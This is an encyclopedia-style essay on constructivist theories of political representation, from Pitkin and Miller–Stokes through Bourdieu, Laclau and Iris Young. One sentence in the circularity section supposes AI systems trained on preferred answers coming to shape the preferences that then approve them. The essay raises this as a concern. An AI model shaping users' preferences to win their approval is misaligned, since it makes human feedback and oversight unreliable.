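# Constructivist theories of political representation: when representatives shape the preferences they represent

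## The standard view of representation, from 1963

Constructivism about political representation is the view that representing people helps create the group, identity or interests that the representative speaks for. Schulte's *Representation in the audience democracy* gives the example of a politician who announces that small ecological farmers share an interest in a new law. The farmers may have had no common view of the law before, but they may then come to see themselves as a group with that interest, and the politician as its representative. This view is unrelated to constructivism in ethics or in theories of learning. It dates back at least to Thomas Hobbes, who held that a people exists only because a sovereign represents it. Fossen's *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation* traces it from Hobbes to a wave of recent work in political theory.

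Constructivists define their position against the standard view, which holds that voters have wishes and interests of their own and that a representative's job is to carry these into government. Constructivists doubt that voters' wishes come before representation. If they are right, asking whether voters got what they wanted is no longer enough to judge representatives.

### Principals, agents and Pitkin's definition

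The standard view is usually formalized as a principal–agent model. Voters, the principals, authorize a representative to act as their agent and hold the representative to account by withholding their votes at the next election. In *When Do Legislators Represent Their Constituents?*, Matsusaka (2025) distinguishes two ways elections might make this work. Voters may choose candidates who already share their outlook, or the prospect of defeat may lead incumbents to act as voters want. Both explanations start from what voters want.

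People have long disagreed about how closely the agent should follow the principal's wishes. A delegate does what constituents want, while a trustee does what the trustee judges best, often with the whole nation in mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* associates the delegate with James Madison and the trustee with Edmund Burke, who told the voters of Bristol in 1774 that a representative owed them "not his industry only, but his judgment". The two labels combine three questions that the political theorist Andrew Rehfeld separates: whose good the representative pursues, whose judgment the representative relies on, and how much the threat of sanctions affects the representative. A member of parliament could, for example, rely entirely on independent judgment while pursuing a purely local advantage.

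Most later discussion starts from Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967), which accepts part of each side's argument. Someone who only carries out orders is a puppet rather than a representative, but someone who ignores constituents isn't representing them either. Pitkin also argued that a representative cannot simply do what the principal would do. She imagined standing in at a financial conference for a man named Jones, who is bad with figures. Jones would be frightened by the numbers and decide badly, and he did not send a substitute to do the same.

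Pitkin concluded that representing means "acting in the interest of the represented, in a manner responsive to ...". *Hanna Pitkin's "Concept of Representation" Revisited* examines a neglected part of this definition, which concerns wishes that nobody has formed yet. Constituents need not have expressed a wish, or even have one, but they must be able to form one. When they do, the representative should fulfil it unless there is a good reason not to, based on the constituents' own interest. Pitkin therefore expected representatives to be always ready to respond, which regular elections secure, rather than to answer a particular demand with every act.

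Much of the standard view depends on whether constituents object. The representative must act so that the constituent "does not object to what is done in his name". An objection is not a veto, but conflict should be unusual, and the representative owes an explanation when it occurs. Schulte points out that the no-objection condition is meaningful only if constituents can judge and act for themselves, because people who cannot object will never be in conflict with anyone.

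Pitkin also wrote that the represented person comes first logically, and that "the representative must be responsive to him rather than the other way around". Michael Saward later attacked Pitkin for taking the represented as given, but *Democratic Representation and the Constituency Paradox* (Disch 2012) finds in Pitkin the beginnings of the opposite idea, that representatives help to create the interests they claim to serve.

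### Measuring the match

Political scientists were testing the standard view before Pitkin's book came out. In *Constituency Influence in Congress*, Miller and Stokes (1963) cited Pitkin's dissertation on the dispute over delegates and trustees, and then studied what American legislators did. According to Page, Shapiro and colleagues, their data allowed the first systematic comparison of sampled public opinion with votes in Congress.

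Just after the 1958 congressional election, interviewers from the University of Michigan questioned the sitting member, the member's opponent if there was one, and a sample of constituents in each of 116 districts. Miller and Stokes then ranked members by their recorded votes and again by the opinions they gave in confidence, and ranked districts by the average opinion of the sampled constituents. They made separate rankings for social welfare, American involvement abroad, and federal action to protect the civil rights of Black Americans. The samples were small, with fewer than 2,000 constituents in all, or about 17 a district. As a check, Miller and Stokes compared the Democratic vote share in their samples with the official returns and found a correlation of 0.93, but they warned that the samples would be less reliable for opinions that vary less from district to district.

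The table gives the correlations they found. A correlation of 1 would mean that the order of the districts perfectly predicted the order of the members, and 0 would mean that it didn't predict their order at all.

| Policy area | District opinion and member's votes | District opinion and member's own opinion | District opinion and member's perception of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social welfare | about 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
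| Foreign involvement | −0.09 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| Civil rights | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.63 |

Miller and Stokes distinguished two ways a district might control its member. The district can elect someone who agrees with it and then votes on their own convictions, or the member can read the district's mood and follow it for fear of losing. On civil rights, the second route explained more than twice as much of the voting as the first, which is roughly how a delegate behaves. On social welfare, the first route counted for twice as much as the second, and voters and members got most of what they knew about each other from party labels. On foreign affairs, members looked to the President for guidance.

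Control also requires voters to pay some attention, but in contested districts fewer than one constituent in five had read or heard anything about both candidates, and well over half had read or heard nothing about either. Yet more than four-fifths of the members who had faced an opponent believed that their record and personal standing had strongly influenced the result. This belief had some basis. In Arkansas in 1958, Brooks Hays lost his seat to a write-in candidate because voters thought him too moderate on civil rights, and every voter in the very small sample from his district knew of both men. Decades later, Ansolabehere and Jones found that voters do hold representatives accountable for their recorded votes.

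Later researchers settled on two measures, which Matsusaka (2024), in *"Congruence" and "Responsiveness" in the Study of Representation*, sets side by side. Write Y for a legislator's vote, 1 for yes and 0 for no, and Y* for what constituents want. Congruence is the match on a single vote:

Congruence = 1 if Y = Y*, and 0 if not

Here Y* is the position of the district's majority. Responsiveness is a slope, β, which a researcher estimates across many legislators, usually with Y* as the percentage of the district in favour:

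Y = α + βY* + e

The term e stands for everything else that affects the vote. If legislators ignored their constituents, and nothing else linked votes to opinion, β would be zero.

The two measures can give different results. Suppose two states have a minimum wage of $11. Citizens of the first move from wanting $10 to wanting $11, and their government does nothing. Citizens of the second move from $8 to $9, and their government raises the wage to $12. By the slope, the second government is perfectly responsive and the first is not responsive at all. Yet the first state now has exactly the wage its citizens want, while the second state's wage is $3 above what its citizens want. The correlations of Miller and Stokes have a similar limitation, since a Congress well to the left of every district could still score 1 as long as the ranking held.

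Matsusaka compared 4,192 recorded votes on 33 state laws with the result in each legislator's district when citizens later forced a referendum on the same law. The votes matched the district majority 66% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. This is probably a low estimate, because laws that provoke a referendum are the most likely to have gone against public opinion. The match was 93% when a legislator's ideology agreed with the district on a law, and 28% when the two conflicted. Most of the agreement therefore came from legislators sharing their voters' views, and little of it from legislators deferring to them.

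All of this work relies on a formula that Pitkin had considered: "the representative must vote as a majority of his constituents would". Pitkin hesitantly accepted it for voting, but doubted that it could cover the rest of the job, such as bargaining, deliberating and speaking.

### When opinion depends on the representative

Miller and Stokes drew their account of influence as a diagram in which every path begins with the constituency's attitude and no arrow runs from the representative back to the constituents. They did worry about one kind of feedback, in which members read their own opinions into the district or drift towards the district's opinions, so they computed their results under both assumptions.

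Preferences are endogenous when the process that is supposed to follow them also helps to produce them. Suppose 40% of a district backs a bill. Its representative favours the bill, spends the spring campaigning for it at meetings and on local radio, and votes yes in the summer, when support has reached 55%. A researcher who polls the district that week would conclude that the vote matched public opinion and that the representative was responsive. Using a poll from before the campaign, the researcher would have concluded the opposite, even though the representative's position never changed.

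Suppose there are a hundred such districts, each starting at 40% support, and their representatives take no notice of opinion. Fifty representatives favour the bill and campaign for it, raising local support to 55%. The other fifty oppose it and keep quiet, so support in their districts stays at 40%. Every vote matches the local majority, so congruence is 100%. The slope is also steep, because the chance of a yes vote rises from 0 to 100% over 15 points of support, or nearly 7 percentage points for each point of opinion.

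Two equations describe the situation:

Vote = a + b × Opinion + u

Opinion = c + d × Position + v

The first is the researcher's equation, in which b is meant to measure how much opinion affects the vote. In the second, opinion depends on the representative's public position, and d measures the strength of that effect. The letters u and v stand for all other influences. Representatives mostly vote for what they have argued for, so their position also affects the vote directly. The first equation has no separate term for this effect, so it is included in u. Opinion and u then rise and fall together.

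Ordinary regression requires that they do not. Finkel (2025), in *Endogenous Regressors*, lists the two standard ways of breaking the rule, and both can occur here: a relevant cause is missing from the equation, and the outcome may act back on its supposed cause, as when a legislator's vote itself persuades people at home. If g is the direct effect of position on the vote, and the remaining influences are unrelated to one another, the slope that the researcher obtains is not b but

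b + g × d × (variance of Position ÷ variance of Opinion)

In the hundred districts, b is zero and the whole slope comes from the second term. The slope can be the same whether the district leads its representative or the representative leads the district, so we can't tell from the slope who leads.

Timing matters for the referendum studies too, because voters cast their ballots after the legislature has acted and after a public campaign. Matsusaka considers this a strength, since people who have heard the arguments and whose votes make law may know what they want better than people answering a pollster. That is reasonable, but legislators are among those making the arguments, so they may have shaped the preferences that voters express.

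Politicians do not fully determine public opinion. In 2000 Alaska's legislature allowed hunters to use aircraft against wolves, overriding a ban that voters had passed less than four years earlier. Voters then rejected the new law, with majorities against it in 29 of 40 House districts. Matsusaka also estimates from regressions that legislators ideologically opposed to a law had about a 20% chance of voting for it where 40% of the district approved, and about a 50% chance where 60% did. That pattern would not arise if legislators were winning their districts over to their own ideology. Districts have some influence on their legislators, but this relationship alone does not show how much.

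### The circularity problem

Better data could in principle fix the measurement problem. A researcher could poll constituents before the representative speaks, or find an event that shifts their opinion without affecting the representative. The problem of justification would remain. The representative in the invented district could defend the yes vote by saying that 55% of the district wanted it, but they wanted it because of the representative's own campaign. By this reasoning, any position is justified if its holder can persuade people to support it, and the most persuasive politician has the best democratic record. Fossen, following Disch, makes the general point that preferences politicians have shaped cannot serve as an independent benchmark for judging those politicians.

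Delegate theorists have no reply, since constituents' wishes are their only standard. Trustees can appeal to constituents' interests instead, but somebody must say what those interests are, and Pitkin relied on constituents' objections to keep the representative honest about them. But a skilled campaign can also persuade constituents not to object. The same question arises when developers train AI systems by rewarding the answers people prefer. If those answers also change what people prefer, their later approval is not independent of the system, just as the 55% is not independent of the representative.

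The words "by itself" leave much open. Surveys and experiments can test the causal claim that representatives influence what their constituents want. But measuring the size of that influence can't settle whether it is legitimate, which is a question about what representatives may do. The representative could have gained those 15 points by publishing an honest estimate of what the bill would cost, or by inventing one. The polls and the congruence score would be the same in both cases.

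## Bourdieu and Laclau on spokespersons who make groups, 1981–2005

The representative who campaigned for the bill changed opinions in a district that already existed. Hobbes made a larger claim in *Leviathan* (1651), that representation creates the group itself. People without a common power are only a multitude, each with a separate will. They become one person when they all authorize the same man or assembly to act for them, and what makes them one is "the Unity of the Representer, not the Unity of the Represented". Each subject also agrees to count as the author of whatever the sovereign does for the common peace and safety, which leaves subjects little ground for complaining that the sovereign has misrepresented them. *Representation as Proposition* (Hayat 2019) takes Hobbes as the archetype of representation as imposition, and contrasts it with representation as a proposition that the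 represented can judge and refuse.

### Bourdieu's circle of delegation

In *Language and Symbolic Power*, the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu (1991) quotes Hobbes on how a commonwealth begins and calls the passage one of the clearest statements of the theory. The book collects earlier essays, and those from 1981 to 1984 apply it to parties, trade unions and churches.

Bourdieu begins with people who share a situation but face it separately, such as workers who each look for a private way out of a bad job. He calls this existence "serial," a word he borrows from Jean-Paul Sartre. To sign an agreement or answer a minister together, such people need someone to speak and sign in their name, and before long they also need an office, a secretary and a rubber stamp. When the French say that the president received the CGT, a large union federation, at the Élysée Palace, they mean that the president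 received a few officials who, for political purposes, were the CGT.

Bourdieu thinks it is about as true that a spokesperson creates the group as that the group creates the spokesperson. The spokesperson has authority because a group stands behind them, but the group can act as a group only because it has a spokesperson. People usually call this delegation, in which an existing group chooses someone and lends that person its power, but that description hides the spokesperson's part in creating the group. Members forget their own part in creating the leader's power and credit the leader with charisma, which is only their belief in the leader. Bourdieu compares this to what Marx called fetishism, in which people treat a thing they have made as if it had powers of its own. This mutual dependence becomes even harder to see once members set up a head office, because the head office, rather than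 the members, then appoints the general secretary.

A name can also help make a group. Activists in southern France gave the single name "Occitan" to many dialects, and called the area where people spoke them "Occitanie". Nobody speaks Occitan as such, according to Bourdieu, but the name could still help create a region if enough people accepted the activists' authority to use it.

Bourdieu calls the abuse that this permits "usurpatory ventriloquism", which means "giving voice to those in whose name one is authorized to speak". The spokesperson supplies both the message and the assurance that it comes from the people. Bourdieu's example is a party official who wants sociologists to study the workers. "I think you should" would be one person's opinion. "We think you should", or "society needs you to", is closer to an order, which members find hard to refuse because it comes from a group they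 belong to.

Bourdieu thinks few spokespersons are cynics. A journalist on the left-wing *Nouvel Observateur* who attacks a rival at the right-wing *Figaro* may be acting only on a professional rivalry. Left-wing readers enjoy the attack anyway, because the two journalists stand in the same relation to each other as their readers do. In the same way, politicians who pursue their own quarrels often serve their voters without trying to, and so can sincerely believe they have no interests apart from their voters'.

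Bourdieu argues that the people with the least political capital have to delegate the most power. Taking part in politics requires free time and cultural capital, meaning the knowledge and ease with language that come from schooling and family. People who have both write the political programmes, and everyone else chooses among the few on offer. The well-off can manage with associations and pressure groups, or simply go about their business, since the existing order already suits them. Workers need a permanent party to count as a political force. They often cannot foresee the questions their delegates will face, so they give them what Bourdieu calls a blank cheque. As a result, political power is most concentrated in the parties that fight the concentration of wealth. Bourdieu concludes that "one must always risk political alienation in order to escape from political alienation", where alienation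 means losing control of one's own power.

### Laclau's chain of demands

The Argentine political theorist Ernesto Laclau started from a different premise, that no group or society is ever complete, but reached a similar description. In *Emancipation(s)*, Laclau (1996) imagines a country in general disorder, where "order" becomes the name of something everyone lacks. No actual government can supply all that people mean by the word, but some particular programme has to stand in for it. Laclau uses the term "hegemony" for this relation, in which one limited thing represents a completeness that nobody can reach.

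If identities are incomplete, a representative cannot merely pass on a finished will. Laclau (2005), in *On Populist Reason*, points out that representatives must defend a group's wishes among people who do not share them, and must show that those wishes are compatible with the interests of the whole community. A member of parliament who argues for higher miners' wages, for example, has to explain why the rest of the country should care, perhaps by describing miners as the people who keep its houses warm, and miners may come to see themselves that way. The representative adds little when the group is an organized profession with settled aims. But people on the margins of society may have no common will to pass on, and the representative then gives them something to identify with. Laclau considers this democratic, because without it these people would have no place in public life.

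Laclau explains how a whole "people" forms by starting from demands, which he treats as smaller units than groups. In *Populism*, he describes residents who ask city hall for a bus to the district where they work. If they get it, the matter ends there, and they have accepted the city's right to decide. A single refusal changes little. But if their neighbours have also asked in vain for water, housing, schools and better security, the fact that the authorities have met none of these demands is enough to create solidarity, even though the demands have nothing else in common. Laclau calls the result a chain of equivalence, which divides society into two camps, the people and those in power.

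The chain of demands also needs a name, so one demand, word or image comes to stand for all the others. To do so, it has to lose much of its own meaning, and Laclau calls it an empty signifier. It becomes emptier as the chain grows longer. Laclau argues that populist slogans are vague because a precise slogan could not unite people who want such different things, not because the thinking behind them is muddled. In the extreme case, the empty signifier is a leader's name.

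Laclau's example is Solidarity, the Polish trade union. In August 1980 workers at the Lenin Shipyard in Gdańsk went on strike over pay and the dismissal of a colleague. A strike committee representing many workplaces then drew up 21 demands, including independent unions, the release of political prisoners, better food supplies, nursery places and shorter waits for flats. A family waiting for a flat and a writer waiting for censorship to end wanted different things, but the same government was refusing both. Within about a year the union had about ten million members. In Laclau's account, the demands of one group of workers in Gdańsk came to stand for a whole popular camp opposed to an oppressive regime.

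The Polish case fits Laclau's theory well, with one exception. Laclau holds that the demands in a chain share nothing positive. But an independent union was a practical means of winning the other demands, which gave Poles a good reason to rally behind that demand rather than the one for nursery places. Laclau allows that "circumstantial reasons" decide which demand comes to represent the rest, but here the reason came from what the demand itself would achieve.

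A chain of demands can also break up. Solidarity's leaders ran against one another for president in 1990, after the Communist government fell. Laclau notes that the word "market" briefly took on a similar role in Eastern Europe, standing for civil freedoms and catching up with the West as well as for an economic system. He discusses Chartism, the British movement for the vote in the 1830s and 1840s, at greater length, relying on the historian Gareth Stedman Jones. The Chartists blamed a corrupt state for every grievance. In the 1840s the state passed milder laws on housing, health and education, which gave people some chance of settling a particular grievance on its own, and the movement lost the enemy that had held it together. Whether a name can unite people therefore depends partly on what happens to their demands. Laclau accepts this limit and says that an empty signifier must keep representing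 the links in its chain.

### Domination or the condition of popular politics

Bourdieu and Laclau both think that scattered people become a political actor through a representative, and that the people at the bottom of society depend on this most. Bourdieu treats the process as a form of domination that sociologists should expose, because someone who speaks for people also speaks in their place. He ends his lecture on delegation by saying that the revolution against the political clergy has yet to happen. Laclau, by contrast, comes close to approving of the process. In his view, a people does not exist until someone constructs it, so there is no truer popular voice for a spokesperson to replace, and democracy itself depends on the construction.

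Neither Bourdieu nor Laclau believes that representatives make groups out of nothing, and much of their disagreement concerns what exists beforehand. Bourdieu's word "usurpation" implies a rightful owner. He thinks people already occupy positions in society, with more or less money and education, and that these positions give them interests whether or not anyone has voiced them. He adds that a completely artificial group would never catch on. Laclau recognizes no such underlying interests, but he does start from existing demands, since the residents wanted their bus before anyone spoke for them.

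Bourdieu's suspicion has the advantage of covering salaries, offices and careers, about which Laclau says much less. An essay in the French magazine lundimatin (2026) complains that left-wing populism, as practised by Podemos in Spain, Syriza in Greece and Jeremy Corbyn in Britain, served only electoral careerism and party manoeuvring, although its writer still finds promise in Laclau's earlier ideas. The essay is polemic and proves little about those parties, but Bourdieu's theory would lead us to expect such a complaint, while Laclau's gives us few ways to investigate it.

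### Can a group disown its spokesperson?

If spokespersons make groups, it is hard to see how a group could turn against its spokesperson. Bourdieu discusses a case from the French revolt of May 1968. Throughout the crisis, a Monsieur Bayet spoke for the *agrégés*, teachers who had passed France's most competitive teaching examination, as president of their society. The society had practically no base at the time, so there was nobody to contradict him, and the press took him at his word. Michael Saward would later distinguish the audience for such a claim from the people it concerns. Around 20 May a second Société des agrégés appeared, with its own general secretary, seal and office. Bourdieu argues that the teachers needed another spokesperson to get rid of Bayet, because if they had protested one by one, they would only have been voicing personal opinions.

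So Bourdieu can explain how a group disowns its spokesperson, at least when its members are as educated as these were. He has more trouble explaining what makes members want to do it, especially when they have little education or free time. Hayat describes such a case. After the revolution of February 1848, France's provisional government set up the Luxembourg Commission to give Parisian workers an official voice and keep them off the streets. The delegates refused to sit until the government met their demands, and their refusal led to the first social legislation in modern France. They later settled workplace disputes and encouraged workers' associations. The government had offered the workers an identity as a peacefully deliberating class, but the delegates made a different one out of older craft traditions and their own earlier plans for association.

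A follower of Bourdieu could reply that the rebels of 1848 were themselves delegates, so one set of spokespersons had merely defied another. That is a fair point, but it does not explain why workers followed the delegates rather than the government. The older traditions seem to be a large part of the reason.

Bourdieu leaves the represented some power. He describes political capital as a kind of credit that exists only as long as people believe in the politician and that a scandal can wipe out. People can also refuse the whole system. When the comedian Coluche announced that he would run for president of France as the candidate of everyone the parties never represent, almost all politicians condemned him, but two-thirds of the public thought he should be able to stand. Bourdieu took this support as a protest against the politicians' monopoly rather than as indifference. He concedes that only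 such protests clearly show that leaders' interests differ from the unspoken interests of their followers, since the leaders control the means of expressing both. This makes it hard to tell, using his theory, whether a group that doesn't protest is content or has been silenced.

In *Pointers on Bourdieu and democratic politics*, the sociologist Loïc Wacquant (2016) gives a more hopeful reading of Bourdieu's work as a study of the social conditions for democracy, understood as a state in which everyone is both inclined and able to take political matters into their own hands. On this reading, dependence on spokespersons results from inequality, and wider access to education and free time would reduce it. This counters the charge of fatalism but gives people who still need a spokesperson no way to choose between two of them.

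### Emancipatory and authoritarian leaders

Laclau has the opposite difficulty, since he values the making of a people but dictators do it too. Pitkin had warned that if representing people only means getting them to identify with you, a dictator may do it better than an elected member of parliament. She therefore wanted to ask when people have good reason to accept a leader, as well as what causes them to. Laclau replies that people can weigh reasons for or against a decision only once they have some political identity, which they acquire through being represented. He may be right about where reasons come from, but this doesn't answer Pitkin's question, because people with an identity can still ask whether their leader deserves their support.

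The mechanism Laclau describes can serve the left or the right. He notes that many former Communist voters in France moved to the far-right National Front. He argues that the Communists had stopped offering a way to vote against the whole system, and that the need for such a vote outlasted any attachment to the left. In *Emancipation(s)*, he had already admitted that the philosophical premises he shared with Jacques Derrida could also support opposing politics. The claim that no society is ever complete can be used to argue for keeping society open or for having someone close it by force. Neither conclusion follows from the claim alone, so a defence of democracy needs some further argument.

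In Laclau's theory, a leader who stops representing the demands in the chain destroys the people that the chain had created. This limit would count against a ruler who ignores his followers, but not against one who serves them faithfully and persecutes everyone else. The second danger is more serious for Laclau, because he defines populism as a part of the community claiming to be the only legitimate whole. He answers that a single name need not silence anyone, and gives the example of Nelson Mandela, who symbolized the South African nation while his movement remained pluralist. The example shows that this is possible, but not what made Mandela different from leaders who silence others.

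Chantal Mouffe, Laclau's long-time collaborator, offers a better answer. She argues that modern democracy combines popular sovereignty with a separate tradition of the rule of law, human rights and individual liberty, and that the link between the two is only historical. A defender of Laclau can then say that his theory explains popular sovereignty, and that the second tradition limits what a leader may do in the people's name. Laclau adds that the people may demand those limits themselves, as when human rights were among the popular demands in Latin America in the 1970s and 1980s. But the protection then depends on which demands happen to enter the chain, and a movement can demand rights for its own members while denying them to its opponents.

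## Iris Young on authorization and accountability over time, 1997–2000

Bourdieu and Laclau explained how a spokesperson can bring a group together, but they said much less about how the group might keep that person in check afterwards. The American political theorist Iris Marion Young was interested in their relationship from before an election until well after it. Her main statement is a chapter of *Inclusion and Democracy* (2000), which a Brazilian journal published in translation as *Representação política, identidade e minorias* (Young 2006). The chapter builds on her essay "Deferring Group Representation" (1997).

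Young wrote during a dispute over whether to take special measures to bring more women, racial minorities and members of other underrepresented groups into legislatures. Some countries required a minimum share of each party's candidates to be women, and Americans were arguing over electoral districts with Black or Latino majorities. Opponents objected that a group such as women has no single set of interests to represent. Young thought this objection came from a mistaken idea of representation in general.

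### Speaking for people without speaking as them

Young rejects the idea that a representative stands in for absent people and says what they would have said. Radical democrats such as Benjamin Barber accept this idea and conclude that representation deprives people of real self-government. Critics of group representation also accept it when they complain that no single woman can speak for all women. Young agrees that nobody can speak as thousands of other people would, but points out that this is true of every legislator. The residents of a big-city district may well share less of a common will than the members of an ethnic group.

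Doing without representatives would not solve the problem. Nobody can attend all the meetings whose decisions affect them. Young, following the political scientist Robert Dahl, notes that even in an assembly of a few hundred people, a few do the talking while the rest listen and vote. The talkers are representatives in practice, although nobody chose them. So if a legitimate representative had to be identical with the people represented, representation would be both necessary and impossible.

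Young's solution comes from the French philosopher Jacques Derrida, who criticized the habit of treating an original as real and everything that follows as a copy. In politics, this habit makes the people's will the original and the representative's act the copy, so any difference between them looks like an error. Derrida's term *différance* plays on a French verb meaning both "to differ" and "to defer", which presumably explains the title of the 1997 essay. Young takes two ideas from it. Representatives and constituents remain different people, and their relationship extends over time, with each moment carrying traces of earlier ones and anticipating later ones. When a member of parliament votes on closing a hospital, for example, the vote should partly reflect what people said at meetings before the election, and the member should already be thinking about how to explain it to them.

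Readers can accept both ideas without accepting the rest of Derrida's philosophy. The ideas change what counts as a failure of representation. Representatives are open to serious criticism for losing touch with their constituents, but not for differing from them. Young therefore treats good representation as a matter of degree. It improves as representatives and constituents renew their connection and worsens as they drift towards a complete break.

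### The cycle

On the delegate view, a constituency is a united group that already has a will and gives it to the representative as a mandate. Young thinks this rarely happens, because most constituencies exist "at most potentially" before the process of choosing a representative begins. An approaching election gives people a reason to find one another, organize, argue about what matters to them and demand answers from the candidates. They are usually too many and too scattered to form a common will, but if the discussion goes well, they produce an agenda of the main issues and the main disagreements about them.

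Suppose residents of a district disagree about their hospital. Some want to keep it, some want to close it and spend the money elsewhere, and some want to turn it into a clinic, so their member of parliament has no common will to carry out. But the member knows that people at every meeting worried about how long elderly patients would have to travel, and that constituents will expect an answer about this whatever the decision. This is enough for authorization in Young's sense, because the member can raise the concern in parliament and constituents can ask about it later.

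In parliament, the member should listen to representatives of other districts and be willing to change position. Young follows Pitkin in rejecting the choice between delegate and trustee, but thinks Pitkin never fully explained how the different aspects of representation fit together. Young argues that they belong to different moments of one process. Constituents authorize the representative, who then uses independent judgment while remembering the earlier discussion and expecting to answer for the result. Constituents then call the representative to account.

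At that last stage, people know things they could not have known when they voted, such as how parliament framed the question and what other districts needed. They discuss the decision again and so continue to form themselves into a constituency. The representative has to tell them what he or she did with their authority and persuade them that it was right.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the political theorist Jane Mansbridge's distinction between two kinds of accountability. Representatives can give an account of what they did and why, or they can face sanctions, as when voters remove them from office. Young wants both, and thinks that existing democracies depend too heavily on sanctions. In many of them, re-election is the only way to hold anyone to account. Young would add oversight boards, commissions to study how policies have worked, regular public hearings, and questions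 and criticism from independent associations. Mansbridge later developed a separate model based on the representative's expectations about the next election. The cycle of authorization and accountability also requires a representative whom people can choose and dismiss, a condition that AI systems do not obviously meet.

### Interests, opinions and perspectives

If constituents have no common will, this raises the question of what a representative represents. Young distinguishes three things that can be represented, a distinction she had already drawn by 1997.

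An interest is whatever a person or organization needs to reach its goals. Tenants, for example, have an interest in low rents. An opinion is a principle, value or priority that guides someone's judgment about what the government should do, such as the belief that it should leave rents to the market. The two can conflict in one person, as when a tenant holds that belief. People usually organize around interests in pressure groups and around opinions in political parties.

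A social perspective consists of the experiences, questions and assumptions that people have because of their position in society. It is a starting point for their reasoning but does not determine their conclusions. Young's example is the *Pittsburgh Courier*, a weekly newspaper for African Americans. Its opinion pages ranged from the libertarian right to the socialist left, and from economic separatism to liberal integration. Yet the paper had a recognizable perspective, because its stories had African Americans as the main actors and its coverage of national events focused on what they meant for African Americans.

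This distinction lets Young answer critics of group representation. Women can share a perspective without sharing interests or opinions, so a legislature with very few women underrepresents that perspective even if women outside it disagree about everything. Young also argues that the state has no duty to help spread illegitimate opinions, such as white supremacy. She considers no perspective illegitimate in itself, although white people's perspective may crowd out others. She therefore accepts freedom of speech and association as the general rule for interests and opinions, but calls for special measures to include perspectives that would otherwise go unheard.

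The political theorist Melissa Williams doubted that anyone could separate perspectives from interests so neatly. She thought a shared perspective limits how members of a group can interpret their interests. Young replied that a perspective does help people work out their interests, but that people in similar positions often find they want different things. Representing an interest or opinion means pressing for a result, while representing a perspective usually means pressing for a starting point for the discussion.

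One of Young's examples suggests that Williams had a point. In 1992 several women who had worked for Senator Robert Packwood accused him of sexual harassment, and many senators were reluctant to hold hearings. Women from both houses of Congress called a press conference to demand an investigation. Young stresses that these women had different interests and values and disagreed about whether Packwood was guilty, but agreed that the charges were serious. They did disagree about his guilt, but they were all calling for a particular decision, and most working women have an interest in Congress taking harassment seriously. The three categories help show what a debate has left out, even though a single speech will often contain all three.

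### What constituents can judge by

The representative who raised support for a bill from 40% to 55% also presents a problem for Young. Representatives in her cycle are supposed to persuade people that they acted rightly, so a skilled one could shape opinion before the vote and then shape how people judge it afterward. Accountability limits representatives' influence only if constituents have some basis for judgment that the representatives did not supply.

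Young's theory offers several ways to judge a representative who shapes constituents' preferences. One is to look at earlier discussion. If most of a district opposed a bill and gave reasons before the representative campaigned for it, anyone can check whether the representative answered those reasons. Another is to look at discussion that the representative does not run, in associations, newspapers and public meetings. Young also wants people to have several representatives for different parts of their lives, in civic associations as well as in government. A nurse might have a member of parliament, a union and a patients' group, and could compare what they say about the same hospital.

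The inclusion of marginalized groups matters here too. In *Social Difference as a Political Resource*, an earlier chapter of the same book, Young opposes the idea that citizens must put aside their particular loyalties in order to deliberate. People in dominant positions tend to mistake their own view for a neutral one, and people in other social positions can expose the mistake. Groups that have long had no influence may also give up on politics, and having their own representatives can draw them back in. Because money gives some groups a much larger voice, Young supports guaranteed media access for poorer groups and public subsidies to help people organize when they have legitimate interests but few resources.

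These measures go well beyond anything in Laclau. A leader who holds weekly rallies may have a very close connection with his followers, but Young also requires constituents to be connected with one another, and she asks whether authorization and accountability are independent and open to everyone. A movement in which all communication passes through the leader would fail on both counts.

The Brazilian political scientist Miguel (2010), in *Perspectivas sociais e dominação simbólica*, nevertheless finds this hope somewhat naive, although he considers social perspectives the most promising argument for bringing more women into politics. He follows Bourdieu in treating politics as a "field", a social world whose rules and manner of speaking newcomers must learn to advance. A woman who enters parliament through a quota will therefore have to talk and act like other politicians, and may lose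 much of the difference that justified the quota. Ordinary citizens remain as dependent on professionals as Bourdieu described. Miguel also doubts that voters can supervise representatives well, given how unequal the two sides are.

This criticism works best against reforms that only change who holds the seats. Young does not rely on those alone and has similar worries about them. She warns that groups with reserved seats may stop organizing, that their representatives may drift away from them, and that parties may co-opt the seats. She suggests that New Zealand's reserved Māori seats had these problems before the country changed its electoral system. She therefore treats reserved seats in elected bodies as a temporary last resort and prefers proportional representation in districts with several members, where people can choose which of their affiliations to vote on. Miguel's point about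 public discussion is harder to answer. The people who most need a check on their representatives are also, on Bourdieu's account, the least able to join associations and attend hearings. Subsidies would help, but a legislature has to vote for them, and its members gain little from closer supervision.

Other critics find a contradiction in the theory. *Does Inclusion Require Democracy?*, which draws on the economist and philosopher F. A. Hayek, argues that Young describes groups as fluid but wants political institutions to recognize them in a rigid way that excludes people. A quota does need a rule about who counts. Young softens this rule by preferring a small committee of women to a single woman as representatives of women's perspective, and by allowing that an Asian American man who grew up and works among African Americans might be able to represent their perspective. But some authority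 must still decide which groups qualify for special treatment, and Oba (2022), in *流動的な集団代表の実現に向けて（1）*, argues that the theory needs a clearer standard for which groups count as oppressed.

A further difficulty is that constituents can't use a perspective to judge whether their representative decided correctly. A perspective leaves people's conclusions open, which is also why it avoids the charge of lumping them together. Two women with much the same experience may reach opposite verdicts on the same vote. Constituents can still draw on their perspective to ask questions that the representative might have preferred to avoid. This is a check on the representative, but a weaker one than a settled view of what the group wanted.

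### Partway to constructivism

Like the constructivists, Young denies that constituents have a common will before representation, and she thinks choosing and questioning representatives turns a potential constituency into an actual one. In explaining why theorists moved towards constructivism, Hayat cites Young's criticism of the "metaphysics of presence", Derrida's term for the belief in an original that comes before its copies.

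But in Young's account, constituents do most of the organizing themselves when an election or a hearing gives them the occasion. Representatives try to persuade them, but do little to define who they are. Constructivists give representatives a larger part. On their view, as Fossen explains it, the representation of women includes how gender differences and women's interests take shape, as well as who gets to speak for women. For Young, social structures put many women in similar positions whether they like it or not, and those positions give them a perspective before anyone speaks for it. A representative can therefore get that perspective wrong. This partly answers Hayat's question to constructivist theories about where the represented get the ability to judge what others say about them, since some of that ability comes from their own experience.

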